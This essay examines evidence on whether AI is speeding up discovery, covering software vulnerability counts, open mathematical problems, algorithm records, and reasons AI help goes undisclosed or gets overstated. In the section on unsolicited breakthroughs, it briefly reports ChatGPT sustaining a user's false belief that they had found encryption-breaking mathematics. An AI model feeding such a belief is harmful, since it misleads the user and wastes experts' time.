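OpenSSL's and Microsoft's counts of fixed flaws have both kept rising. OpenSSL fixed nine more flaws in late August (窓の杜, *「OpenSSL」に9件のセキュリティ欠陥、v4.0.2/v3.6.4などが一斉公開*, 2026), 14 in its next update (Root.cz, *OpenSSL opravuje kritickou chybu v DTLS umožňující vyzradit obsah paměti*) and another 16 at the start of December (Linuxiac, *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft's total was more than 5,100 by 10 November (Krebs, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Microsoft fixed more flaws in October alone than in all of 2025.

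| | All of 2025 | 2026, METR's count | 2026, later count | Latest yearly pace against 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 69 (14 October) | about 10 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | about 78 (1 December) | about 14 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | | nearly 3 times |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | over 5,100 (10 November) | nearly 5 times |

These numbers are better evidence than a count of papers because a flaw normally gets an entry only after someone responsible for the software has confirmed it. A writer from OpenSSL says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that the project received a little over 400 reports in 12 months and published 43 CVEs from them, so about nine-tenths of the reports never entered these numbers.

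AI's contribution to the rise is harder to measure. METR found signs of AI use in the discovery of 15 of cURL's 36 flaws, but for 14 of them the only sign was that the finder works for an AI security company. Only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 CVEs had any such sign, although the company credits AI with helping to find so many. Some of the extra flaws may also come from people searching harder with older methods because they fear what attackers will do with AI.

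The evidence is clearer for cURL's October release. AISLE (2026), which sells an AI security system, announced that the system had found 18 of the 24 flaws. AISLE has a commercial interest in this claim, but its press release quotes Stenberg praising the "vast amount of detailed and accurate findings". One flaw the system found in cURL had been there for 25 years.

METR found that the more serious categories of flaw generally grew less. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that cURL had published only two high-severity flaws since 2021 when it prepared to announce a third in October 2026. Stenberg's newsletter of 14 November reports that Anthropic found the third. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google rated 39% of the flaws that AI had probably discovered as low-risk, compared with 69% of the others. Google's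 researchers think this is largely because people direct AI agents at the most sensitive software.

The standard for counting a flaw as a vulnerability can also change. In November Anthropic's free scanning service sent cURL 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were real bugs but too harmless to count as vulnerabilities, three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The project had been raising its requirements for the lowest severity level, partly because of such reports. Some flaws that would have counted in the spring no longer do, so cURL's later figures understate the rise.

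Stenberg also noticed that AI tends to find bugs that no user has ever run into. Fixing them still improves the program, but by less than the raw count suggests.

### How many of them attackers use

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a list of flaws that it has confirmed attackers have used. It added 245 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries*. METR found that by early August 2026 the agency seemed on track to exceed that number, but its list was growing clearly more slowly than the number of CVEs. METR also cites VulnCheck, a security company with a broader list. VulnCheck counted 10% more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of CVEs rose 45%.

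Other counts show more growth. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco Talos found a 37% rise in additions to CISA's list over a year, while all reported flaws rose 105%. Google's own records show that attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. METR found that the number of CVEs had matched the 2025 total by early August, which is a similar rise. On Google's figures, then, exploitation has grown roughly as fast as discovery. But Google counts only a dozen or two exploited flaws a month, and its researchers, quoted in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, say that one campaign can easily change such small numbers.

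METR points out that exploitation can come long after discovery, so the gap in CISA's figures might close later. But the security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). If that is typical, the delay explains little of the gap.

Discoveries can be useful even when few of the flaws are exploited. If maintainers fix a flaw before any attacker learns of it, the discovery has served its purpose, but the flaw never appears on CISA's list. Some of the flaws are also clearly dangerous. An AI agent found one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and a group of attackers was using it within four days of the announcement. The low number of exploited flaws is a reason not to treat every CVE as important, but it is a poor measure of how many were worth finding.

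### Short lists and uncertain dates

For mathematics, METR looked at lists of open problems drawn up in advance. In August it could credit AI with helping to solve three of them in 2026, and called this weak evidence of acceleration.

Ben Green's list of 100 open problems is the best one for this purpose, because mathematicians had been solving them at a steady rate. METR found 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, a little under two a year. In the eight months or so after Green's revision of December 2025, mathematicians and models solved three more, if the non-sofic group counts as a whole problem. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro solved another, and Ma, Tang and Xu solved the third. At the old rate, eight months would produce about 1.2 solutions on average, and three or more would occur by chance about one time in eight, so these solutions aren't enough to establish that the rate has changed.

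METR learned even less from the other lists. The Open Problems Project has 78 problems on geometry and computing. People had solved 17 of them, mostly before 2011 and none with AI. Hilbert's 1900 list had no dated solution after 1998. The Millennium list had one, for the Poincaré conjecture, from 2002 and 2003.

The Millennium list now provides the strongest evidence of any of the lists. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis stand, AI systems solved two of its problems in less than three months, after mathematicians had solved one in 26 years. Chance is not a plausible explanation for that. Adding the lists together would count some proofs more than once, though. The Riemann hypothesis is also on Hilbert's and Smale's lists, so a single proof changes three of METR's series.

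The Erdős problems are numerous enough to show a trend, but nobody has reliable dates for the solutions. Thomas Bloom warns that his Erdős problems website records when he learned of a solution, not when someone found it. By that record, the ten old solutions that GPT-5 located in 2025 would look like new discoveries from that year. METR instead used the year of the paper that the site cites for each solution. These dates are better, but they keep changing as people find forgotten papers, and METR calls the result very weak evidence.

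### A million conjectures by New Year

METR also quotes an easily tested forecast from August 2026 by Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań. AI had already surprised him once, when GPT-5.4 solved a problem he wrote for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark in one of 11 attempts, according to NDTV's *"Deeply Impressed"*. He now predicted more than 1,000 proved conjectures a month, with the pace increasing, and "at least a million proven conjectures" and solved problems by the end of the year. He also thought that about 99% of the questions then open would be answered.

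The figure of 1,000 a month was not absurd, given that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on one day in October. But at that rate, the total from August to December would be only 5,000. To reach a million, the monthly number would have to grow more than fivefold every month, from 1,000 in August to about 800,000 in December. A million is equivalent to almost 1,400 releases the size of OpenAI's.

The prediction about open questions has failed just as clearly. The Erdős website listed 652 unsolved problems in September. If 99% of them had answers, only about seven would remain. Of the 68 problems that Bloom picked for their difficulty and interest, 51 were still open at the end of October.

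A count of conjectures is a bad target because a program can generate easy ones without limit. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, according to Aarhus University. Naskręcki's total would count each of these the same as the Riemann hypothesis.

More cautious judgements from the same month also look wrong in hindsight. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the remaining Millennium problems as equally out of reach for AI and humans. In September, OpenAI announced its proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

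### Seven records

METR's third group contains seven long-running efforts to make algorithms better. None showed a clear change of slope by August.

| Series | Progress | Known part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess engine | about 50 Elo (rating) points a year since 2013 | one change that made it 0.6% faster |
| nanoGPT speedrun, the time needed to train a small language model | little from January to August 2025, regular since | five contributions, a small share of the total |
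| CIFAR-10 speedrun, the time needed to train an image classifier | latest accepted record about 23% below the previous 2.59 seconds | set that record |
| Gurobi, a commercial solver for planning problems | 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in the releases of 2022 to 2025 | none |
| MIPLIB, a public library of such planning problems | most new solutions in late 2019 and early 2020 | none stated |
| Hutter Prize, for compressing a fixed part of Wikipedia | no new record since October 2023 | none |
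| Matrix-multiplication exponent | from 2.3737 to 2.371339 since 2010 | none |

Several of these series could hardly have shown a break in January 2026. Gurobi publishes one release a year, and METR's data end with the 2025 release. The exponent for matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices, has improved only six times since 2010, so half a year without a new record isn't evidence either way. Progress on the nanoGPT record did speed up, but in September 2025, and METR can't rule out that people were using AI without saying so. Only Stockfish has a long series of frequent measurements that continues into 2026 and shows clearly steady progress.

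The flat trend still puzzled METR, because AI systems have beaten individual records cheaply. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set several for about $500 a run. Part of the explanation is that these records were for problems outside the seven series, as with their fast kernel. AlphaEvolve's method for 4 by 4 matrices can't affect the exponent series either, since applying it repeatedly gives an exponent of about 2.79, far worse than the 2.37 that mathematicians have proved possible. Experts have worked on the problems in the seven series for years, whereas people using a model to beat any record they can are free to choose problems that fewer people have tried.

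Another part may be arithmetic. Suppose that each attempt to improve an algorithm gives a result of random quality. The first attempt sets a record, the second has one chance in two of beating it, the third has one chance in three of beating both, and so on. A thousand attempts will produce about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 = 7.5 records on average, and ten thousand will produce about 9.8, so ten times the effort adds two or three records. If one attempt in a hundred finds a software flaw, however, the same increase in effort takes the count from 10 to 100, as long as there are flaws left to find. Real engineers build on the last record instead of starting afresh, so this example understates how many records extra effort produces. But the same increase in effort will usually raise a count of flaws much more than a count of records.

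### Money, difficulty, secrecy or bad data

METR offers four explanations for the difference between fields and leaves the choice among them open.

Money is the simplest explanation. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would donate up to $100 million of credits for its Mythos Preview model to people who find and fix flaws, and other companies have similar programmes. Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens in one search for weaknesses in cryptography. METR mentions no programme on that scale for chess engines or solvers. But money can't explain everything. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek says people have spent a great many tokens on the nanoGPT speedrun with little result.

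The second explanation is that some kinds of discovery are harder for a language model. A security flaw may involve only a few lines of code and come with an attack that either works or doesn't. An improvement to a mature algorithm can take a long time to verify, even by computer. For example, a gain of one Elo point raises the expected score against an equal opponent by about 0.14 percentage points, which even 20,000 games can't reliably detect. Algorithms are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear against Weitzman's model, in which discoveries come fastest where testing is easy.

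Secrecy, the third, surely hides some progress in training language models. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a training process that made its token generation more than 15% more efficient, but outsiders can't use that work to break a public record. Anthropic also limits what the public version of Claude Fable 5 will do for people who develop frontier models, so competitors in the speedruns may have weaker help than Anthropic's staff. Secrecy also affects the flaw counts, because large cloud companies often fix the flaws AI finds in their own services without requesting a CVE.

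The last explanation is bad data, which certainly applies to Gurobi and the Erdős list.

Stockfish helps to separate these explanations. Its code is public, and a third party plays every development build 20,000 times against the same old version on the same machine, so neither secrecy nor poor data can explain its steady progress. The remaining explanations are a lack of spending, difficulty, and the arithmetic of records. Someone could test these by spending $100,000 on the same model for Stockfish and for a program like OpenSSL, and publishing all the failures. If Stockfish then improved much faster than 50 points a year, a lack of spending would have been the main obstacle. If it didn't, but the model found dozens of flaws in OpenSSL, difficulty would be the better explanation.

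Discoveries that AI companies may be keeping secret need a different test. If their private algorithms are far ahead of the public ones, the computing power they need to train a model of a given ability should be falling faster than the speedruns suggest. An auditor with access to their training records could check this without publishing the algorithms.

The number of software flaws found also depends on how many are left. Cisco Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. The rise would then come from a large stock of neglected flaws, much as the overhang hypothesis predicts, and discoveries would later fall towards the rate at which programmers add flaws in new code. The evidence from cURL is mixed. AISLE says other AI systems had stopped finding vulnerabilities in cURL by August, when AISLE submitted 29 findings and the maintainers accepted 28. Anthropic's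 scan in November found mostly harmless bugs, but 18 more CVEs were waiting for the next release. If cURL's count stays high through 2027 while its maintainers keep the stricter standard, either more flaws remain than Talos thinks or newer models are finding flaws that older ones missed.

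## Why real contributions can go unreported

A model's help enters the public record only if someone publishes the result and mentions the model. People often have reasons to skip one of these steps.

Many researchers see no reason to mention a model's help. They pay for the model as they pay for other software, such as spreadsheets, which they don't credit either. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, names itself as co-author in its notes on each change to a program, but users can turn this off, and some delete the line.

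### One disclosure for about forty papers

Few journal authors who use AI disclose it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the methods and acknowledgements of about 75,000 papers published since 2023. They found 76 that disclosed help from AI with the writing, or about one in a thousand. They also estimated actual use from the wording of papers, much as Kusumegi and colleagues did. For early 2025, they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. About 70% of the journals had a policy on AI, which nearly always required disclosure, but AI use grew about as fast in those journals as in the rest.

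The real gap may be smaller. Some journals ask for the disclosure in a separate section before the references or in a cover letter, where this search could have missed it. Estimates based on wording can also mistake formulaic technical prose for a chatbot's. And the method can't distinguish using AI to correct punctuation from using it to come up with ideas. It shows that most authors who use AI don't disclose it, but it doesn't show that they are hiding AI's role in discoveries.

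Authors disclose much more about their AI use when a conference gives them a place to do it. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found statements about AI use in 64% of papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference and 40% of papers accepted in 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Nearly all the ICLR statements mentioned editing the text, and 16% mentioned code. But 95 unrelated papers contained an identical statement that an LLM had taken no part in the ideas or the experimental design. These statements may be true, but they are poor evidence that LLMs played no such part, because the wording was copied.

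For 2027, ICLR made the section compulsory. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the statements in 160 of the new submissions. In 37, authors credited AI with help on the research itself, such as ideas, analysis or proofs, and in another 24 they described an AI doing research work largely on its own, such as running experiments. Together these are 38% of the sample. Models had improved since the year before, so the new rule may not be the only reason the statements were so detailed. Still, how much outsiders learn about a model's part in research seems to depend a good deal on whether authors are asked to report it.

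### What an honest author risks

*The transparency dilemma* reports 13 experiments on how people react to someone who admits using AI. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Participants consistently had less trust in people who disclosed AI use than in those who didn't, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust was even lower when a third party exposed the use.

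An author who wants to keep readers' trust therefore has to guess how likely exposure is. If exposure loses twice as much trust as disclosure, for example, staying silent loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. Exposure is less likely when a model supplied an idea than when it wrote the text, because readers may recognize chatbot prose but can't tell a model's idea from any other.

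These experiments covered supervisors, professors, analysts, investment funds and others, but not scientists announcing a result. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes an experiment closer to this case. Niszczota and Conway asked 402 people in the US about researchers who delegated part of their work to an LLM or to a PhD student. Participants found delegating to the LLM less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher less with future projects and expected the work to be less accurate.

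Experts may be more tolerant. According to Leysen and colleagues' summary of *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated abstracts written by people, generated by an LLM or edited by an LLM. Experts who knew which was which rated all three versions higher than those who had to guess did.

Leysen and colleagues knew of no study that tests whether human referees rate a paper lower solely because it discloses AI use. They tested AI reviewers instead, which some conferences have begun to use alongside people. They changed only the statement about AI use in 150 of the ICLR papers and had six AI systems rate the different versions. Disclosing AI help with the writing, the code or the research made no significant difference to the ratings. But three of the six systems gave significantly lower ratings to versions with a statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and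 all six did so for versions with a statement that AI had done everything.

They also simulated a conference that accepted about a quarter of its papers and used a single AI reviewer. When that reviewer was one of those that penalised the agent statement, between 8 and 18 of every 100 accepted papers lost their place because of the statement, in addition to those that would have lost it in a second review anyway. The result is preliminary because each level of AI use was described in only one wording. If it holds up, the penalty falls mainly on the disclosures that matter most for counting model-led discoveries.

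Authors can avoid a bad reaction from readers by being vague about their use of AI. Most of the real ICLR statements said AI had "assisted", which could cover any share of the work. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), one researcher preferred to "keep it high level" and another would mention AI only if its part was substantial, because they worried about how readers would react.

### Bylines and patents

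Even authors who want to give a model full credit usually can't list it as a co-author. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose rules many journals follow, excluded AI from authorship. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), they did so because authors have to answer for errors, which an AI system can't do. The ACM, a large society for computing research, also bars AI authors, but requires people to disclose any content they create with generative AI. He and Bu mention one exception, a Stanford conference on AI agents for science that requires AI systems to be first authors.

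These rules are sensible, but they move credit from the author list, which anyone can search, to the acknowledgements, which people word as they like. Acknowledgements can leave out a lot. Hsu's, for example, did not mention that the main idea of his physics article had come from GPT-5.

A company can lose patent protection by crediting a model as an inventor. Under the US Patent and Trademark Office's current rules, set out in *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), only a person can be an inventor, and that person must have formed a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan isn't enough. The office treats AI as a tool like laboratory equipment, even when the AI generates ideas, and tells examiners to reject claims in any application that names an AI system as an inventor. Otherwise, it generally presumes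 that the people named are the real inventors.

These rules still applied in late November 2026, according to *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring. In one of the guide's examples, an engineer who develops a design for a device and uses AI to model its performance may well count as an inventor. But the firm warns businesses not to assume the same of someone who gives AI a broad objective and adopts whatever it proposes.

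Nobody can validly patent an invention that no person conceived, as Sterne Kessler's *When AI is the inventor the patent problem starts before filing* explains. Naming someone who didn't conceive it only leaves the patent open to challenge. However, applicants generally don't have to tell the patent office that they used AI unless its use is material to whether they should get the patent, according to Novak Druce Carroll's *AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026).

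Together, these rules give a company reason to describe its scientists' part as large and the model's as routine. If it says publicly that a model designed a molecule by itself, competitors can use that as evidence against its patent. R&D World's *When AI does the inventing the patent system doesn't want to know* reports that companies have been filing patents on AI-assisted discoveries and listing their scientists as inventors. Many of those scientists may deserve the credit, but nobody seems to have measured how often the rules lead a company to play down what a model did.

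A patent could record both the human's and the AI's contributions. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried for years to get patent offices to name his AI system DABUS as an inventor, and nearly all refused. Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted a compromise that lists Thaler as the inventor, "who prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to create the invention". Thaler objected that DABUS doesn't work by prompting, but readers would learn far more about an LLM's role from a line like this than from the information a US patent is required to include.

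### What companies keep to themselves

A patent application at least makes the invention public, usually 18 months after filing, whereas a trade secret hides both the invention and the model's part in it. A drug company can't hide a molecule it wants to sell, but a company can hide a cheaper manufacturing step, a profitable trading rule or a better way to train a model, because outsiders see only the results. Stricter rules on who counts as an inventor make secrecy more attractive for a finding that came mostly from a model.

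AI developers have especially strong reasons for secrecy, because a method that makes training cheaper would help their rivals just as much if they published it. They often announce that a model helped without revealing what it found. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself", according to R&D World, and said early versions had helped debug its training and manage its deployment. Such statements give competitors no method to copy, but they also leave outsiders unable to check whether the model found a new one.

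Some findings are made public later. When Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, a scheduling rule found by the system had already been running in the company's data centres for more than a year. By METR's definition, the rule became a discovery only when Google published it.

### Help too small to announce

A model may fix a bug, find a reference or prove a lemma (a minor result used in a larger proof). Contributions like these can be valuable without giving anyone a reason to announce them. The chemist in Demski's anecdote got his synthesis to work and, as far as anyone knows, went on with his project.

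Researchers also think much of this help doesn't need to be disclosed. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose AI use in various tasks, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average rating was 3.54 for proposing new hypotheses but 2.46 for finding relevant literature. Respondents also thought disclosure was less necessary when a person closely supervised the AI.

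Useful literature searches rarely make news. GPT-5's search for old Erdős solutions became widely known mainly because of the false claim that followed. If 1,000 researchers each saved a week with such searches, together they would gain about 20 years of working time, but no single search would warrant a press release.

### Strangers with a breakthrough

Other results go unreported because nobody will read them. In August 2025 the New York Times reported on Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto who had spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe they had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He wrote to security specialists and government agencies, but hardly anyone replied. He finally asked Google's Gemini, which put the chance that the discovery was real at close to zero.

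Experts used to be able to dismiss many unsolicited messages at a glance because the sender didn't know the terminology or the standard results, but a chatbot can now supply both. Imagine a mathematician receives 200 unsolicited proofs a year, one of which is correct. Checking them all at two hours each would take her 400 hours, or ten working weeks. She could reasonably delete them all, but the correct proof would then go unread.

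Most people capable of a real discovery used to have colleagues who could vouch for it. A model can now supply expertise that its user lacks, so people without such colleagues may make discoveries too. The employee who urged Claude on in Anthropic's zeta-function project had no mathematical training, but he worked at a company with mathematicians who could look at the result. Someone outside the company with the same transcript might have waited a long time for a mathematician to reply.

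An unknown author has a better chance of being noticed with a result that is quick to check, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture or a proof in Lean. An amateur with a hypothesis about a disease would have to persuade a laboratory to spend months testing it.

### When the model gets too much credit

Companies that sell models benefit from announcing discoveries, so they are tempted to overstate what their models did. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported using GPT-5 with a robotic laboratory in Boston to run more than 36,000 experiments on making proteins. Over six months, they brought the cost 40% below the previous benchmark. R&D World noticed that GPT-5 was the subject of nearly every active verb in OpenAI's post, including "designed", "identified" and "proposed".

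Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told the magazine that people had improved the quality of the reagents and made judgement calls that the model couldn't. They had also decided when to show it a preprint on the best existing method. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory had set the earlier benchmark, called the resulting recipe "broadly similar" to his own. Still, GPT-5's contribution seems to have been real, because it proposed the most important reagent change before it had access to the preprint or the internet.

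Nobody applied for a patent on this work. If the two companies had wanted one, their lawyers would have needed to show that people conceived the recipe, using GPT-5 as a tool. The companies' account of the same six months of experiments could therefore have emphasized either the model or its users, depending on whether they wanted publicity or legal protection.

Individuals also have motives to publicize or hide their use of models. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Peter Woit remarked that Hsu was an AI entrepreneur with a reason to promote the idea that AI can do theoretical physics. He expected physicists who mainly want more papers in their own names to use models in the same way without mentioning it. If he is right, the public hears about the models mostly from people with a commercial interest in promoting them.

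### Thirty true claims among 330

Unreported contributions can combine with exaggerated claims, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose models lead the work on 1,000 real results in a year. People verify and publish 30% of them, and credit the model in 10% of the published results.

| What happens to the result | Number | Adds to the field's published total | The public sees it as a model's discovery |
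|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody verifies or publishes it | 700 | no | no |
| People publish it without crediting the model | 270 | yes | no |
| People publish it and credit the model | 30 | yes | yes |

If companies, enthusiasts and people in Brooks's position also make 300 false claims, the public sees 330 claims, of which 30, or about 9%, are true. Someone who investigated a few of them would probably conclude that models discover almost nothing, even though there are 33 real results for every one the public can see.

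The 9% depends heavily on how people report and check results. If authors credited the model in half of the published cases, there would be 150 true claims among 450, or a third. If a quick check removed nine-tenths of the false claims instead, there would be 30 true claims among 60, or half. Models would have produced the same 1,000 results in both cases, so the share of public claims that turn out to be true is a poor guide to how much models are discovering.

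### How much silence can explain

A large wave of discoveries would increase the number of published results even if researchers didn't credit the models. In the example, the 270 uncredited results still appear in journals under people's names. If the field used to publish 2,000 results a year, it now publishes 2,300, an increase of 15%. If models had led 2,000 published results, the total would have doubled.

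In METR's totals, Microsoft's count of flaws rose steeply, although few entries showed any sign of AI. Records for algorithms showed no clear acceleration. Unreported AI use can't explain this, because a record counts even if the engineer who set it never mentions using a model.

The total number of results could stay flat even if models led many of them, if those results replaced human-led ones. A scientist who has time to write only three papers a year may base them on a model's ideas instead of her own. Models would then deserve much more credit than they get, but the field would not be moving faster, so this would not be a wave. If the model's ideas were better than hers, though, results could become more important without a simple count showing it.

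If language models were producing a large wave of useful results while totals stayed flat, people would have to be withholding the results themselves or leaving them unverified. How plausible this is depends on the field. A mathematician gains nothing by hiding a proof, and companies that sell models are eager to announce one. If the number of solved problems stayed flat for years, that would be strong evidence against a hidden wave in mathematics, although some correct proofs might be unread in experts' inboxes. Flat public totals would be much weaker evidence in the training of language models, where companies keep their best methods secret.
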